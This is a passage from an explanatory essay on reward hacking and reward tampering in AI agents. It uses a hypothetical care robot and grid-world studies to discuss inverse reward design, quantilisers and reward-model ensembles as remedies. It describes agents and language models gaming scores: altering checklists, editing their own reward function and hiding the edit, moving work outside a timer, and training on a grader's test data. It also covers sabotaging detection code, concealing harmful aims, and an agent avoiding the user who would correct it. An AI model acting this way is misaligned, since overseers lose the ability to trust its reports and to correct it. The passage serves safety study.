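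The amount of information this bound requires depends on the numbers assumed. Suppose the safety threshold is 0.5 on Marklund and colleagues' scale, optimising an arbitrary reward achieves 0.001, and p is one in a billion. D is then about 4 bits, and the reward needs about 4 billion bits, or 500 megabytes, which a large company could collect. They reach far larger figures because they suppose specifying one safe outcome for the grid could take terabytes.

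The proof also assumes that learning the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. The paper extends the proof to groups of similar outcomes and argues that this hardly reduces the burden. But a moral principle such as "do not deceive the people who oversee you" applies to outcomes that look nothing alike, and neither version of the theorem accounts for that. The result is therefore a serious warning about rewards that a designer specifies case by case, but weaker evidence about a learner that can apply principles.

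In this model, the danger comes from competence, so simple or random behaviour is safe. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information the designer can supply, there is some reward that improves on the starting point when optimised by a limited amount. They call this Goldilocks' law. The care robot's early training is an example.

### Hacking a reward and tampering with it

Rewriting the simulator is a different kind of failure from neglecting privacy. Reward hacking means scoring highly without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Reward tampering means interfering with the process that produces the reward, and Ji and colleagues class it as a special case of hacking. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) study tampering separately in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* and divide it into two types.

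| Failure | What the care robot might do |
|---|---|
| Hacking without tampering | Stop knocking, because only safety and comfort earn reward |
| Tampering with the function's input | Hold a picture of a sleeping patient in front of the monitor |
| Tampering with the function | Rewrite the scoring program, or pressure the nurse whose ratings train it |

Adding privacy to the reward would fix the first failure but not the other two. The boundary isn't sharp, however. Skalse and colleagues point out that a reward function could penalise tampering if the state recorded its effects.

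### Would a maximiser seize its reward?

Abel and colleagues report two arguments against building ethical agents with reinforcement learning. Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser would cheat by altering its reward signal. Daniel Dewey argued in 2011 that people don't treat goals as numbers to maximise, so designers would need another mechanism to keep the agent's goals aligned with their own.

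Abel and colleagues reply that Bostrom's argument applies only to an agent that doesn't know its reward function and tries to receive as much reward as possible. An agent that knows the function uses it to judge its plans. Suppose the care robot's function gives 5 for a day of good care, and the robot could rewrite it to give 100 every day, whatever the quality of care. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive rewrites the function, because 100 is more than 5. An agent that judges plans by its present function leaves it alone, because it predicts that the rewrite would lead to a neglected patient, which the present function scores at 0. Abel and colleagues reply to Dewey that aligning goals is an open problem but not an insurmountable one, and that their own model, which treats the right reward as a hidden fact, is meant to address it.

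The reply to Bostrom works if the reward function is correct and final, but a learned one is neither, since people expect to correct it. Everitt and colleagues examine this case in a small grid world where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the reward for each object.

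| How the agent judges its plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will receive | Changes the function to reward both objects, then collects both |
| By its present function, allowing for later changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| By its present function, as if that function would always guide it | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds after the correction |
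| By the user's intended reward, which it tries to learn | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The first agent behaves as Bostrom predicted. The second is the agent in Abel and colleagues' reply, and it foresees that a corrected reward function would lead it to abandon the rocks. It does not seize its reward, but it stops the only person who could correct the function from doing so. For a moral reward, this may be worse than the original problem, because people would most want to correct an agent whose morality was wrong.

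The third agent accepts correction because it ignores how correction will affect its later behaviour. It also has no reason to seek correction, much like the indifferent agent in Armstrong's paper. If its route to the rocks did not pass the user, it could keep collecting them indefinitely. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce such agents.

The fourth agent resembles the one that Abel and colleagues propose elsewhere in their paper, so that model is a better answer to the objection than their direct reply. Both agents have the weakness of depending on a designer's assumption about what the user's feedback means. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may treat a valid correction as uninformative. The agent might also value information so highly that it interrogates the user by force.

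The direct reply also does not cover tampering with the function's input. If the robot's known function scores camera images, a plan to put a high-scoring picture in front of the camera will score well. In another of Everitt and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. As one remedy, they consider rewarding the agent for what it believes about the world, since an agent that taped up the pictures would know they were fake. The reward function would then have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly, which nobody can yet guarantee for a large neural network.

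All these results describe the incentives of agents that plan explicitly, under stated assumptions, such as that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. Reward training adjusts a language model's behaviour without giving it a reward function to use when choosing actions, so whether it learns to pursue the task, the score or something else is an empirical question.

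### What large models have done

In an early experiment, Anthropic trained a model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways. A model that had learned to flatter users went on to alter a checklist to hide that it hadn't finished a task. Models that had learned to alter checklists went on to modify their own reward function, and even to edit a file to hide the change. The training did not include examples of that last step.

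The designers of that experiment had built in the temptations deliberately, whereas *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in November 2025, used real coding tasks from the company's training. The researchers first told a model about ways to cheat, either in additional training documents or in its instructions, and then trained it on tasks where those methods worked. One method was to end a program with a signal that made the tests appear to have passed.

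The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated to those tasks. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. When they asked about its goals, in half of its responses it privately reasoned about harmful aims while presenting itself as well-intentioned. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

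When the researchers changed the training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but its wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. The most likely explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it something general about itself, beyond the cheating itself, only if it classes the cheating as wrong.

In this study, a flaw in the scoring of computer programs changed how the model treated the people overseeing it. This matters for any design that adds a moral reward to a task reward, because such designs assume that a flaw in the task reward affects only the task. The researchers had supplied the knowledge of how to cheat and selected vulnerable tasks, so their figures are not estimates of how often a scoring flaw has this effect in ordinary training.

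Newer models still find loopholes. *Reward Hacking*, a page of notes on Anthropic's 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two that the model found in tests of automated AI research. When asked to speed up a training program, it moved the work into a function that ran outside the timed section, so the timer recorded almost no time. In a forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. The first case is close to tampering with an input, because the timer worked correctly but its reading no longer reflected how long the program took.

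### Doubting the stated reward

One remedy is for the agent to treat the reward it receives as evidence about what the designer wanted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and others proposed this method, called inverse reward design, in 2017. The agent infers which intentions would have led a sensible designer to write this reward for the environment the designer had in mind.

Suppose the designer tested the care robot in a ward without cameras, and the reward does not mention them. A camera in a patient's bathroom might be harmless, or it might be a serious wrong worth −50. The designer would have written the same reward in either case, so the reward is no evidence about which is true, and a robot that gave the two possibilities even odds still does. If a bathroom camera in a new ward would improve safety by 2, its expected value is 2 − 25 = −23, so this robot does not install it, although a robot that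 took the reward literally would.

As in Cake or Death, the result depends on the starting odds and on the list of possibilities. If the chance that the camera is wrong is 1%, its expected value is 1.5 and the robot installs it. A robot also ignores privacy if its list leaves privacy out. A robot that suspects everything new is too cautious and may refuse to use an unfamiliar bandage. The method works best for things the designer knows were absent from the tests.

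### Optimising less

Another remedy is to stop optimising before the proxy and the true value diverge. Skalse and colleagues mention quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser starts from a distribution of ordinary behaviour, such as what human nurses do, and chooses at random from the top fraction q of that distribution, as ranked by the reward.

This limits the harm even if the reward is badly wrong. Suppose one in 10,000 of the nurses' plans is disastrous and the robot chooses from the top 1%. In the worst case, all the disastrous plans are in that 1% and make up one in 100 of the plans there, so the risk can rise at most a hundredfold. An unrestricted maximiser would pick a disastrous plan every time if the reward ranked it first.

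A one-in-100 risk is still far too high for a robot that makes a choice every hour. A larger q lowers both the risk and the benefit. The starting distribution also has to be acceptable. A quantiliser based on what the landlords in the divided city do would mostly keep refusing tenants. A quantiliser based on what nurses do can't do anything that no nurse would ever do, which rules out the discoveries people want very capable AI to make. Marklund and colleagues accept this limit on an agent's capabilities and consider it an open problem to reduce the risk without it.

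Choosing when to stop optimising is also hard. Gao and colleagues could see the peak because they had a gold score. A designer of a moral reward has no such score, and could train the agent on it directly if one existed. Aouad and colleagues partly address this by tying the limit to the amount of data. Their formula requires about 100 relevant comparisons to choose from the top 1%, which is a KL divergence of about 4.6. It assumes that the comparisons are informative about the true reward, so it would not apply to comparisons by raters who never think about privacy.

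### Checking feedback against other feedback

Developers can also train several reward models and trust an answer only when the models agree. Suppose three models score one answer 9, 9 and 2, and all three score another answer 6. The first answer has the higher average, but a cautious developer who goes by the lowest score would choose the second. Aouad and colleagues cite work in which such groups of models and deliberately pessimistic scoring reduced over-optimisation.

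Using the lowest score from three reward models catches mistakes that the models make independently. If all three learned from raters who overlooked the same flaw in a business plan, all three will score the plan too highly. Training each model on feedback from a different group would help, but then a low score may reflect a real moral disagreement, and using the lowest score would give every group a veto.

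Tampering needs a different kind of check. Everitt and colleagues mention decoupled feedback, in which people judge hypothetical situations as well as the one the agent is in. A care robot might charm or frighten its patient into giving high ratings, but it gains little by this if the reward comes from nurses on another ward who assess descriptions of what it might do. The nurses still need accurate descriptions, and if the robot writes them, it can mislead the nurses too.

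Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophe applies only to a fixed reward, and they suggest that agents might keep learning people's preferences while they act. People could then add privacy to the care robot's reward, but only if they noticed the problem in time and the robot let them make the change. The second agent in the grid world had reason to avoid such a change.
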